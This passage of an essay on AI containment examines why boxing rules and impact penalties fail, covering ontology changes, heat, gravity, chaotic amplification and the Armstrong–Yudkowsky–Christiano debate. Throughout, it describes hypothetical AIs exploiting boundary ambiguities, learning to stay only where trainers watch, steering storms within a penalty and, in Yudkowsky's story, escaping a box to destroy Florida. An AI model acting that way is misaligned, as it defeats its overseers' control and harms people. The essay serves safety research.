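He tried this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the AI still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The new corridor's middle place corresponded to the old second and third places with a probability of about one half each.

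This result is sensible for a goal at the end of the corridor, but less so for a boundary in the middle. Suppose the rule had confined the AI to the two left-hand places, with a utility of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The same map would give the five places utilities of 1, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, so the AI would treat the third place, where the boundary used to run, as about half permitted. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and needs too much computing for large ones.

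*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives some reason to hope that ordinary boundaries would survive a change of physics anyway. It proves conditions under which a quantity in one model must also be present in another. The conditions concern two separate parts of the world, such as two chunks of gas in the same container. The quantity must explain everything the two parts have in common, and it must be possible to work the quantity out from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. Any other model that makes the same predictions about the two parts, and fully explains the connection between them, must contain enough information to recover the temperature. So de Blanc's AI would probably still have temperature somewhere in its quantum model, even if atoms weren't basic in that model.

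The position of a wall also seems a good candidate, since photographs from two cameras each reveal it and have little else in common that bears on it. But the theorem doesn't say where in the AI's model to look for the wall. It also requires errors to be small only on average over the situations that the models expect. Errors could still be large in unusual situations, which an AI looking for a way around the rule might exploit.

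### Shutting down, or learning the boundary by reward

One remedy Armstrong and colleagues offer is to give the AI a motivation to shut down if it finds itself outside the box. This could help if thieves took the machine, or if a copy escaped with its motivation intact. But it relies on the same definitions of "outside" and "itself" as the original rule. An AI that has pushed its walls outwards would still class itself as inside, and a modified copy may no longer have the motivation to shut down. With the Sun-centred coordinates, the machine would switch itself off within a millisecond, but that failure is safe and the builders would notice the mistake quickly.

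Their second remedy is for the AI to shut down when its ontology changes, so that people can check whether the rules still mean what they should. This is a better answer to unknown physics, because nobody has to foresee the discovery. But it is hard to decide what counts as a change. *Ontology identification* argues that an AI would probably find more efficient ways of representing ordinary things long before it discovered new physics, and such changes can also make a goal stop referring to what it was meant to. If every such change triggered a shutdown, the oracle might never finish its week's work on AIDS, but if only large ones did, a series of small changes might move the boundary without triggering one. The people checking would also have to understand the new model well enough to identify what represents the box in it.

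The third is to teach the boundary by reward instead of defining it in writing. Trainers would reward the AI for staying inside and penalise it for leaving, and it would learn from examples what "inside" and "itself" mean. This avoids having to define lead. But *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a trade-off in which rewards make safe behaviour easier to teach but harder to verify. An AI that seems to have learned to stay in the building may have learned to stay wherever its trainers can see it, and the two lessons might lead to the same behaviour in every training example. Training also covers only the ways out that the trainers have thought of, and the untested cases are likely to include distilled copies and unfamiliar physics.

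The remedies would work better together than separately, because a learned boundary could handle everyday cases and a shutdown could limit the damage when the AI's model changed. The builders would still have to decide which departures from the box to forbid.

### A stray electron and a stream of electrons

Suppose everyone, including the AI, agrees exactly on what the AI is and where the box is. The simplest rule is then that no part of the AI may leave the box. Armstrong and colleagues object that a single stray electron would break this rule. Any working computer is liable to lose an electron now and then, and it can't keep in its heat or gravity either, so even a harmless machine would break the rule. But the builders can't simply exempt electrons, because an AI might use a deliberate stream of them to take over computers outside.

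Limiting the number of electrons that cross the boundary doesn't help much either. A static shock from a door handle moves something like a trillion electrons and does no lasting harm. A malicious one-megabyte program contains about 8 million bits, so if the presence or absence of one electron stood for each bit, roughly 4 million electrons could in principle carry it, a few hundred thousand times fewer than in the shock. These electrons are no different from those in the shock and cross the same boundary, but they are dangerous because a computer on the other side responds to their pattern. Neither the pattern nor the computer's response is a fact about where the AI's parts are.

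## Why no physical system is cut off from its surroundings

Some heat, vibration, gravity and stray electrons escape from any working computer. People who object to a literal ban on outside effects often treat three claims as one: isolation is never exact, the escaping influences are usually tiny, and some outside systems amplify them. Basic laws of physics determine whether isolation can be exact. The size of an influence depends on the machine, and its growth depends on what it meets outside, so each must be calculated separately.

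### The one exact guarantee

Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places and times that a signal from it could reach. These make up the event's future light cone. The name comes from a diagram in which time runs upwards and space lies flat, so that the growing circles of light from a flash stack up into a cone. Quantum physics allows measurements on distant particles to match in surprising ways, but nobody can use the match to send a signal or change anything at the other end.

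This guarantee needs no walls and holds whatever the AI does, but light crosses the 21.5-metre cube from the LessWrong post in about 72 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Switching the machine off does not stop effects that have already left the cube. They can be 300 metres away a microsecond after the AI acts, reach the Moon in 1.3 seconds, and be 1.8 × 10¹⁴ metres away within a week, forty times as far as Neptune.

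The expansion of the universe protects galaxies more than roughly 16 billion light years away, which are receding so fast that no signal sent today will ever reach them. For anyone closer, the light cone only sets the earliest time an effect can arrive.

### Heat from erasing information

When a computer erases a bit, it sets a memory cell to 0 whether the cell held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states of the cell become one. But the laws of motion for the computer and its surroundings together never merge two states into one, so the difference between the two cases must remain somewhere else, usually in the random motion of atoms.

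The physicist Rolf Landauer drew the consequence in 1961, and Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, defends it against critics. Any operation that merges two logical states must increase the entropy of the rest of the machine or its environment. (Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see.) If the entropy leaves as heat at absolute temperature T, each erased bit costs at least

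kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The argument implies that a rule cannot let heat out and keep all information in. The heat from an erased bit is physically different depending on whether the bit was a 0 or a 1, although the difference is spread over so many atoms that nobody could ever read it.

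Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper about software for designing low-energy circuits, puts the energy of a switching event in CMOS, the standard chip technology, at about a million times the limit, and argues that the limit therefore hardly matters to today's designers. At that ratio, a computer that draws 1 megawatt for its switching would need about 1 watt at the limit.

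Suppose the AI in the cube runs on 1 megawatt, about as much as a small data centre uses. Over a week, it gives off 6 × 10¹¹ joules of heat, equal to the energy of about 145 tonnes of TNT. Spread over the week, this heat is fairly harmless. The walls and roof would have to shed about 430 watts per square metre, less than half the intensity of strong sunshine. If a light breeze of 3 metres per second carried the heat away, the air just downwind of the building would be about 0.6 °C warmer.

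The AI could also store the heat in ice, but the ice would change the outside too, by cooling the ground and air around the building. About 1,800 tonnes would absorb the week's output by melting, and would fill only a fifth of the cube. Better insulation would slow the exchange of heat with the surroundings but not stop it.

### What reversible computing would change

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and in principle a computer doesn't have to erase anything. It can run a calculation forwards while keeping all the intermediate results, copy the answer to a blank part of its memory, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results by undoing them. Bennett notes that any deterministic calculation can take this form if the machine keeps a copy of its input. On ideal hardware, the heat from each step approaches zero as the machine runs more slowly.

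Some critics think that ordinary computers are already exempt from the limit. The philosopher Orly Shenker argues that a deterministic computer is in only one state at each step, so two states never merge. Bennett replies that the hardware still performs an operation that could have merged them. During that operation, a part that was confined to one position becomes free to move between two, and the machine gets no work out of releasing it. This wastes energy in the same way as letting a gas leak into an empty bottle and then compressing it again. Because the computer follows a single chain of states, somebody could rewrite the program in reversible steps, but until they do, each erasure still wastes energy.

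Bennett accepts a different objection, from John Earman and John Norton, that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. He says the principle is, in a sense, a restatement of that law. The objection matters for debates about what the principle explains, but the AI still cannot avoid the heat.

The AI in the LessWrong post has a deadline and a fixed volume, so it can't run arbitrarily slowly or keep unlimited intermediate results. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) work out how to compute with the least energy under such limits. They divide a calculation into stages and let the machine store a limited number of checkpoints, which are saved copies of its state. With room for eight checkpoints, the machine can complete up to 128 stages and clear everything except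 the answer without erasing. With more stages, it must erase at least once. Each extra checkpoint doubles the number of stages but nearly triples the number of steps, and at a finite speed every reversible step gives off some heat too.

For this reason, erasing can save energy even when the machine could avoid it. In one of their examples, the machine has room for four checkpoints, and an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible step. In a long calculation, the schedule that uses the least energy advances four stages at a time, with nine reversible steps and one erasure. That takes 17 units of energy, or 4.25 per stage, compared with 9 per stage for a machine that erases every old checkpoint. This saves more than half the energy, but the machine still gives off a good deal of heat.

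Engineers have started to build such machines. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made test chips using adiabatic switching, in which voltages change gradually and most of the switching energy returns to the power supply. In an August 2025 test, the Ice River chip from the London company Vaire Computing used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. If the whole cube saved the same proportion, the heat it releases in a week would fall from the equivalent of 145 tonnes of TNT to about 100.

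A more ambitious design stores each bit in the spin of a single particle and computes by rotating the spin. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, simulates such a logic gate at 4 kelvin. With the losses he assumes for an existing device, the gate dissipates about 125 times Landauer's limit for that temperature. He thinks a better device could go below the limit, as reversible gates can. But removing each joule of heat at 4 kelvin takes more than 300 joules of refrigeration. Loss estimates that, including refrigeration but not the control electronics, his gate would still use 100 to 30,000 times less energy than the best conceivable conventional gate. The machine would also need to correct its errors, which is a form of erasure because it turns many wrong states into one right state.

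Reversible computing might therefore cut the heat enormously. A single reversible step has no known minimum heat above zero, but a machine of finite size that has to finish in a week will still give off some heat.

### The pull of a moving mass

A mass M pulls on a body at distance r with an acceleration of GM/r², where G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. If the mass moves a short distance d directly away from the body, the pull falls by about

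2GMd/r³.

Moving a 1-kilogram object by 1 metre changes its gravitational pull 1 kilometre away by 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres per second squared. In one second, that change would shift a freely floating object by about 7 × 10⁻²⁰ metres. LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves from colliding stars, needs vacuum pipes several kilometres long to detect mirror movements of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which is about fifteen times as large.

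A ten-tonne lorry in ordinary traffic changes the pull about a million times as much when it drives 100 metres along the same line. A person a kilometre from the AI's building could not distinguish the AI's gravity from that of the neighbours.

A machine whose parts never moved would still change its gravitational field a little, because the heat it gives off carries away mass. By E = mc², the heat that leaves the cube during the week has a mass of about 6.7 milligrams. The LessWrong post's exemption for waste heat therefore already implies a small exemption for gravity.

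The machine also recoils when it moves something. To push a kilogram one way, it has to push the floor, and with it the Earth, the other way. The Earth is about 6 × 10²⁴ times as heavy as the kilogram, so it moves about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ metres for every metre the kilogram moves. This makes no practical difference to somebody a kilometre away. Far out in space, however, the Earth's movement cancels most of the effect of the kilogram's, and the change in gravitational pull falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the third.

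Neighbours notice vibration more easily. Engineers often mount machinery on springs, which pass on only part of a rapid shake. If a machine naturally bounces on its springs once a second but shakes ten times a second, about a hundredth of the shaking force reaches the floor. Slow movements get through almost in full, because the springs have to carry the machine's weight. Floating the machine on magnets wouldn't change this, since the magnets push down on whatever supports them.

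### Whether anything can hide gravity

A metal box can screen out an electric field because charges come in two signs, and those in the metal move until they cancel the field. Gravity has no negative mass to do the cancelling. Chruściel (2016), in *Anti-gravity à la Carlotto-Schoen*, gives a short proof that Newton's theory rules out a gravity screen reaching to great distances:

- Suppose that some patch of empty space, extending out to infinity, has no gravitational force in it.
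- Outside matter, the equation for Newtonian gravity has such smooth solutions that the field in one patch determines the field in all the connected empty space. So there is no force anywhere far from the matter.
- The total pull through a large sphere is proportional to the mass inside it. With no pull, the mass inside adds up to zero.
- Since no mass is negative, there is no matter inside at all.

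Although nothing can hide a mass in Newton's theory, some rearrangements of the mass have no effect outside. Newton showed that a spherical shell of any size pulls on outside objects as if all its mass were at its centre. Birkhoff's theorem gives a similar result in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, even when the matter moves. As long as the matter stays perfectly spherical and nothing enters or leaves, the field in the empty space around it depends only on the total mass. A one-tonne spherical balloon could swell from 1 metre across to 10 metres without changing its pull a kilometre away. This doesn't help much with the cube, because a robot arm, a pump or a printing press breaks the symmetry as soon as it moves.

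General relativity allows the distant part of a gravitational field to be replaced without changing the field nearby, even when the field is not symmetrical. In *On the Asymptotics for the Vacuum Einstein Constraint Equations*, Corvino and Schoen start with the gravitational field of an isolated system at one moment, in space without matter. They keep the field unchanged inside any chosen bounded region and make it exactly equal to a Kerr field, the field of a rotating black hole, outside a large ball. They do this by blending the two fields in a shell between some large radius and twice that radius. The blend breaks Einstein's equations slightly, and after a first correction the remaining error has ten independent parts. Adjusting the ten numbers that define a Kerr field removes this error. These numbers describe the total energy (one), the momentum (three), the angular momentum (three)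 and the position of the centre of mass (three).

The inside of the region therefore determines very little about the field far away. An earlier version of the result does the same for fields that are momentarily at rest, using the simpler Schwarzschild field of a mass that doesn't rotate. *Constructing Solutions of the Einstein Constraint Equations* describes this version as arranging the gravitational fields in a ring-shaped zone so that everything beyond the zone is exactly Schwarzschild.

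The theorem does not show that an AI could hide its movements with such a shell. It proves that suitable fields exist but gives no way to make them, and it describes only a single moment. Afterwards, disturbances in the shell and the region can spread outwards at up to the speed of light, so the distant field is guaranteed to stay unchanged only until they arrive. The total mass remains detectable throughout.

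In *Localizing solutions of the Einstein constraint equations* (2014), Carlotto and Schoen construct gravitational fields that vanish outside a cone, however narrow. Massive bodies in separate cones can then have no effect on one another for any chosen length of time, which is impossible in Newton's theory. Carlotto and Schoen also conjectured that the field inside the cone could weaken with distance at the normal rate, and *Optimal shielding for Einstein gravity* (2024) reports a proof.

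Gravity still gets out here, but only in some directions. The cone extends to infinity, and Chruściel explains that it must have some width. A region without gravity can't completely surround a region that has it, because the total mass would then be zero and there could be no gravity inside either. So even in the most favourable mathematical case, shielding the neighbours on one side of the building means letting the field out on the other.

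Quantum gravity may make it even harder to isolate a region. *Holography and Localization of Information in Quantum Gravity* (2023) examines whether, once gravity is included, someone can change the state of one region without affecting the rest of space until a signal has had time to arrive. Donnelly and Giddings (2017), in *How is quantum information localized in gravity?*, find that this is possible when gravity is weak and not itself quantum, because a region can then hold information that can't be determined from the fields outside. They expect complications in the full quantum theory. On a competing view, which *Holography of Information in a Ball of Finite Radius* (2024) describes as promising, everything that can be known about the inside of space is also available near its boundary at infinity. If that is right, even information has no strict location. Nobody has a complete theory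 of quantum gravity, and the question makes no practical difference to confining an AI's effects to a building.

### How a small push grows

The French mathematician Émile Borel published the best-known example of amplification in 1914. He imagined a gram of matter far beyond the solar system moving by a centimetre, and argued that the change in gravity would soon make the paths of molecules in a gas on Earth unpredictable. Later writers usually put the gram on a distant star. The change in gravity travels at the speed of light, so it takes years to arrive, but the paths then diverge almost immediately.

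A rough calculation for air shows why. A nitrogen molecule has a width w of about 0.37 nanometres. Between collisions it flies a distance ℓ of about 70 nanometres, which takes about 0.15 nanoseconds. If something shifts its path sideways by a tiny distance δ₀, it hits the next molecule slightly off-centre and bounces away at an angle that differs by roughly δ₀/w. By the time it has flown the distance ℓ to the following collision, the shift has grown to δ₀ × ℓ/w, or about 190 times what it was. After n collisions it is

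δₙ = δ₀ × (ℓ/w)ⁿ.

Once the shift is as wide as a molecule, the molecule misses something it would otherwise have hit, and different collisions follow.

A distant mass pulls neighbouring molecules almost equally, so the starting shift δ₀ depends only on the small difference between the pulls. For two molecules one flight ℓ apart, moving a mass M by a distance d changes this difference by about 6GMdℓ/r⁴, where r is the distance to the mass. If 1 kilogram moves 1 metre at a distance of 1 kilometre, δ₀ is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹ metres. After ten collisions the shift is 2 × 10⁻²⁶ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus, but after about 17 it is as wide as a molecule.

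| What moves | Collisions until the paths differ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10-tonne lorry, 100 metres, 1 km away | about 15 | 2.2 nanoseconds |
| 1 kilogram, 1 metre, 1 km away | about 17 | 2.6 nanoseconds |
| 1 gram, 1 centimetre, 4 light years away | about 43 | 6.5 nanoseconds |
| 1 gram, 1 centimetre, 10 billion light years away | about 60 | 9 nanoseconds |

Distance and weight hardly matter here, since a push a billion times weaker needs only about four more collisions to have the same effect. Recoil, which Borel's example leaves out, hardly matters either. If the gram were moved on a planet the size of the Earth, four light years away, the planet would move slightly the other way. This would weaken the gram's effect several billion times and delay the result by about four collisions. Making the AI quieter or moving it to the Moon would not keep every molecule on its original path either.

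The calculation treats molecules as tiny billiard balls. It shouldn't be taken literally for shifts of 10⁻⁴⁹ metres, because quantum mechanics doesn't give a molecule a path anywhere near that precise. The quantum uncertainty in a molecule's position would grow to the width of a molecule within a collision or two. But collisions still multiply small differences very quickly, whatever causes them.

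None of this changes the air's behaviour in any way a person could detect. A litre of air contains about 2.4 × 10²² molecules, and its pressure and temperature depend on averages over all of them, which stay the same when individual molecules swap places.

Amplification can also affect things people care about, such as a lottery draw. Suppose a lottery machine tumbles balls 4 centimetres wide, which travel 20 centimetres between hits at 2 metres per second. By the same formula, each hit multiplies a small shift by about five. The kilogram a kilometre away initially shifts a ball by 4 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, and this grows to the width of a ball after about 33 hits, or a little over three seconds. Moving the kilogram before the draw could therefore change who wins, as could the lorry, a cough in the audience or the random motion of the air in the drum. Each number would still have the same chance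 of being drawn.

Many other systems reduce differences. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts, and a thermostat corrects a small change in a room's temperature. Most walls, parked cars and bridges near the AI's building would be in much the same state a week later whether or not the machine had run. The weather is the most important exception.

### How far ahead the weather depends on small things

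Weather forecasts get worse with time because small errors in the starting measurements grow. If errors doubled at a constant rate, each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by the same amount of time, so good enough measurements could in principle support a forecast for any date. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however good the measurements are. He argued that small whirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors on small scales grow faster and then spread to larger scales. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before.

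Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size, and each halving of scale multiplies this time by 0.63, the ratio that the standard theory of turbulence gives. The steps then take 5, 3.2, 2.0, 1.2 days and so on, and even infinitely many of them add up to only 13.5 days. An arbitrarily small disturbance would therefore change the large-scale weather in about two weeks.

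The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts actually comes from a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days, according to Vonich and Hakim (2025) in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They also describe later experiments with more detailed models, which put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

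Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to produce forecasts for 2020, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of each one until it matched the real weather as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. On average, they reduced the error at ten days by 86%, and in the longest runs the forecasts kept some skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere may be predictable on large scales for at least a month, and that rapid growth in small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on the larger scales.

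This evidence is interesting but inconclusive, because the adjustments were made with knowledge of the weather being predicted. Some of them probably corrected mistakes in GraphCast rather than in the measurements. The same adjusted starting conditions reduced the four-day error by 62% in GraphCast but by 21% in Pangu-Weather, another AI model.

AI weather models also seem to lack the fast growth of small disturbances that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, compared them with models that calculate the weather from physical equations. Very small disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physical models, while disturbances of every size grew at about the same steady rate in the AI models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) similarly reports that errors in four recent AI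 models correctly spread to larger scales, but that very small errors grew too slowly at first.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to coarse-graining. The AI models learn from records that leave out small and fast movements of the air, so they learn the average effect of these movements without the errors that come with them. The researchers tested this on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, by training twelve neural networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. The networks with the most complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps had no rapid error growth and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour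 steps showed something like rapid error growth and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

These results weaken the case for a limit of a month or more, because GraphCast learned from the same kind of coarse records and would be expected to underestimate how fast small disturbances grow. Vonich and Hakim can answer that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, including its small whirls. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn against assuming that an AI model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a physical one, and nobody can run the real atmosphere twice to check which is right.

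For a spatial restriction, the disagreement is mostly about how soon a small disturbance changes the weather. GraphCast is chaotic too, and small differences between two of its forecasts double about once a day. Suppose a machine changes the wind speed somewhere by 10⁻¹⁹ metres per second, roughly what the kilogram's changed gravitational pull would do in one second at a distance of a kilometre. The change has to double about 66 times to reach 10 metres per second, which takes a little over two months at one doubling a day and eleven months at the five-day rate from 1966. The true disturbance would be smaller, because gravity pulls neighbouring parcels of air almost equally, but making it a thousand times smaller adds only ten doublings. If Lorenz was right about the small scales, the change would need only a few weeks to grow this large.

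The machine's heat is a far stronger disturbance than its gravity, so it would affect large-scale weather sooner. A week of harmless computing could determine which town a storm hits the following season, and a rule that counted every difference outside the building would count that storm as one of the machine's effects. But the machine would not make storms noticeably more common, and this kind of stability in the odds is central to the philosopher Adam Elga's account of approximate isolation.

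## When everything counts as an effect, and whether probabilities rescue the rule

If a quiet week of computing can change which town a storm hits the following season, designers can't forbid an AI to make any difference outside its region. They could instead lower the AI's score for each thing it affects. In his Arbital article on low impact, Yudkowsky argues that such a penalty might not restrain the AI at all. His argument is about low-impact AI in general, but it also applies to a spatial restriction, which only leaves the things inside the region out of the count.

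### A penalty that is the same for every action

Suppose the AI chooses the action a with the highest value of

E(U | a) − λN(a),

where E(U | a) is the action's expected utility, N(a) is the number of things it affects, and λ sets how much each affected thing costs. Yudkowsky's objection then has four steps:

1. N(a) counts a thing as affected if the action changes its state at all, however slightly.
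2. Every action slightly changes everything in its future light cone. So does every decision inside the machine, because transistors move electrons when they switch.
3. N(a) is therefore the same enormous number for every action.
4. Subtracting the same amount from every total doesn't change which total is highest, so the AI acts as if it had no penalty.

In the broomstick example, one, two and three broomsticks had expected utilities of 0.95, 0.9975 and 0.999875. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 per affected thing, and in the AI's crude model of the world each broomstick affects three things. Subtracting the penalty leaves 0.89, 0.8775 and about 0.82, so the AI uses only one broomstick. Now suppose the AI learns about atoms and gravity. One broomstick affects all the Earth's atoms, roughly 10⁵⁰ of them, and a second broomstick affects the same atoms. The penalty no longer depends on the number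 of broomsticks, so the AI goes back to using as many as it can get.

The second step is hard to deny, given how heat and gravity spread. The third isn't quite exact, since an action taken a second later has a slightly smaller future light cone. But that would only give the AI a reason to delay acting, without giving it any reason to be careful.

Counting departures from a baseline doesn't help much either. If the baseline is the AI doing nothing, doing nothing gets no penalty and every other action gets the full penalty. The AI will do nothing if that penalty is larger than the value of the task, and otherwise the penalty won't affect how it does the task.

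### Passing every test with a crude model

Yudkowsky also worries that this failure could appear late. During training, the AI may model the world as a fairly small number of objects with a few causal links between them. Most actions then leave most objects untouched, so the penalty works and the AI behaves as intended. If the AI later adopts a better model in which every action affects everything, the same penalty no longer distinguishes one action from another. Arbital calls this a treacherous context change, in which a design that looks safe in one setting becomes dangerous in another. The change might come only after the AI has become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

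In the ontological crises de Blanc describes, a goal loses its clear meaning when the AI changes its model. Here "affected" still has a clear meaning in the better model, but it now applies to everything.

Designers could watch for this by recording the penalty for each action the AI considers. The penalties would probably bunch together as the model improved. But this warning would be useful only if the model improved slowly enough for somebody to read the records, and if the AI still let people change the penalty.

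### Steering weather that would have changed anyway

The first step of the objection is the easiest for a designer to avoid, because a penalty can depend on how much an action changes things rather than on how many things it changes. Arbital considers a penalty proportional to the expected distance between two outcomes:

E‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖.

Here π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and π is the policy the AI is considering. The double bars stand for a distance between outcomes, such as the total distance between the atoms' positions in one outcome and their positions in the other. An atom across the galaxy that moves by far less than its own width then adds almost nothing to the total.

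This works for rocks and walls, but not for the atmosphere, which contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules. After a few years of mixing, even a small change to the weather leaves a typical molecule in an unrelated place, on average about 10,000 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been, for a total of about 10⁵¹ molecule-metres. An AI that only calculates incurs almost exactly the same penalty as one that steers a hurricane. Scattering a billion tonnes of buildings by 100 metres would add only about 3 × 10³⁹ atom-metres, less than a hundred-billionth of that total.

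Yudkowsky calls this problem permissiveness inside chaotic systems. If the AI is going to move all the air molecules anyway, it can steer them to suit its goals without increasing its measured effect. It could deliberately cause a hurricane in a chosen area or destroy a target with lightning. Excluding the AI's own building from the measure makes no difference, because nearly all the affected air is outside it.

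He mentions a possible fix, counting only foreseeable effects. The AI can foresee a lightning strike that it aims at a target, but not what its exhaust fans will do to next year's hurricanes. He worries that this confuses what the AI knows with what actually happens, and asks whether the AI could release poisons into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt.

Whether probabilities rescue the rule depends on what the AI has to foresee. Suppose a poison kills one person in a thousand, at random, in a city of a million. The AI can't name any of the victims, but it can foresee about 1,000 deaths. If the rule covers only harm to identifiable victims, it would permit the poison. If it instead compares the probable number of deaths with and without the poison, the poison would count as a very large effect. This second version would still permit a poison that the AI wrongly believes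 to be harmless, as would any rule that an AI applies using its own judgement.

### Comparing the odds

Armstrong had already explored penalties based on probabilities in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a 2012 LessWrong post. The AI would estimate how likely various futures were if it acted, and how likely they were if a random event cancelled its action. The penalty would depend on the difference between the two estimates.

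Armstrong pointed out that the order of the calculation matters, and wanted the AI to estimate the probabilities with and without the machine running before taking the difference. Suppose a storm will hit one of 50 towns, all equally likely, and running the machine changes which one in a way nobody can predict. Each town has a 2% chance of being hit whether or not the machine runs, so the difference is zero for every town. But if the AI first compares the two futures and then averages, it finds a 98% chance that the storm hits a different town. The expected distance on Arbital uses the second order, which is why changes in the weather dominate it.

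Yudkowsky criticized the idea in the comments, predicting that an AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects, the large consequences of tiny disturbances. Paul Christiano, who had helped with the post and later became a well-known AI alignment researcher, shared his pessimism about the project but not this criticism. Christiano first argued that the AI can always do nothing, so if its utility lies between 0 and 1, it never gains by accepting a penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful action a penalty smaller than the utility it adds.

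Yudkowsky didn't see how that dealt with the butterfly effect. Even a different pattern of transistor firings inside a sealed box would have growing effects outside it. So the AI would always choose whatever its designers had defined as doing nothing. It would then pursue its other goals using everything the definition left open, such as the timing of its display or the radiation from its circuits.

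Christiano replied that the penalty concerns the AI's beliefs. Take any statement about the future, such as "a hurricane will hit Florida next year", and compare

P(statement | electron pattern 1) with P(statement | electron pattern 2),

where P is the AI's own probability. The two patterns may well lead to different weather, but the AI has no idea which pattern leads to which weather, so the two probabilities are nearly equal. He also made a stronger claim that doesn't depend on ignorance. Many chaotic systems with a lot of random input settle into a stable spread of outcomes. What he did now would hardly affect the odds of a coin toss tomorrow, he wrote, even if he were omniscient.

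Christiano's measure also seems to handle the steered hurricane. To aim a storm at a town, the AI has to know which push will send it there. Choosing that push then raises the AI's own probability that the storm hits the town from 2% to nearly 100%, so the penalty is large.

The same measure distinguishes the two cases where a simple limit on escaping electrons failed. A static shock hardly changes the probability of anything important, while a stream of electrons that carries a program into a computer raises the probability that the computer will run that program from almost zero to almost one.

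### The sneeze and the hurricane

Yudkowsky answered with a story. Someone asks an oracle AI whether a program, Turing machine 29038402, ever halts. The AI answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and carefully destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Christiano accepted that the sneeze might be causally connected to the hurricane, but denied that it changed the hurricane's probability, because many equally important factors are random. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the parity of a million events, meaning that it happens if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event always changes the outcome, but someone who is unsure about the other events learns almost nothing about the outcome from that change.

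The mathematics is short. Suppose there are n independent bits, and bit i is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. For a single bit, the chance of an even total minus the chance of an odd one is (1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ, or 1 − 2pᵢ. When independent bits are added together, these differences multiply. Since the two chances also sum to 1,

P(odd) = ½[1 − ∏(1 − 2pᵢ)],

where ∏ means the product over all n bits. Now add one more bit, which the AI controls. Changing it from 0 to 1 turns every odd total into an even one and every even total into an odd one, so the probability of an odd total moves by exactly ∏(1 − 2pᵢ).

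With 1,000 bits and p = 0.01 for each, this product is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. An AI that is 99% sure of each bit would therefore change the odds by less than two parts in a billion.

| Uncertain bits, each with p = 0.01 | Chance of an odd total | Shift when the AI flips its own bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 82 percentage points |
| 100 | 43.4% | 13 percentage points |
| 1,000 | almost exactly 50% | 0.00000017 percentage points |

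When the pᵢ are small, the shift is roughly e⁻²ᵐ, where m is the sum of the pᵢ, or the number of bits the AI expects to get wrong if it guesses 0 every time. The shift reaches 1% only if m is about 2.3 or less. This limit is the same for a thousand bits or a trillion, so to foresee the effect of an action as small as a sneeze, an AI would have to be right about nearly every other event of that size.

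The weather isn't literally a parity, but Christiano said that the hurricane needed only to be sufficiently sensitive to many different inputs. Hurricanes also don't have a 50% chance, but the example is easy to adjust. Suppose there are six separate groups of uncertain bits and a hurricane occurs only when all six totals are odd. Its chance is then about 1 in 64, and flipping one bit doesn't change that.

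This condition excludes influences that push consistently in one direction. A machine that warmed the sea off Florida would make hurricanes more likely, and random events elsewhere would not cancel the change. So the parity argument covers the AI's stray electrons and perhaps its gravity, but only some of the effects of its waste heat.

Christiano's argument doesn't require the universe to be random. For a deterministic universe, he appealed to Yao's XOR lemma. Roughly, if a computer of limited power makes some mistakes when it guesses each of many independent bits, it can hardly do better than a coin toss when it guesses their parity. The AI's limited computing power then replaces randomness in the argument.

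### What trace distance measures

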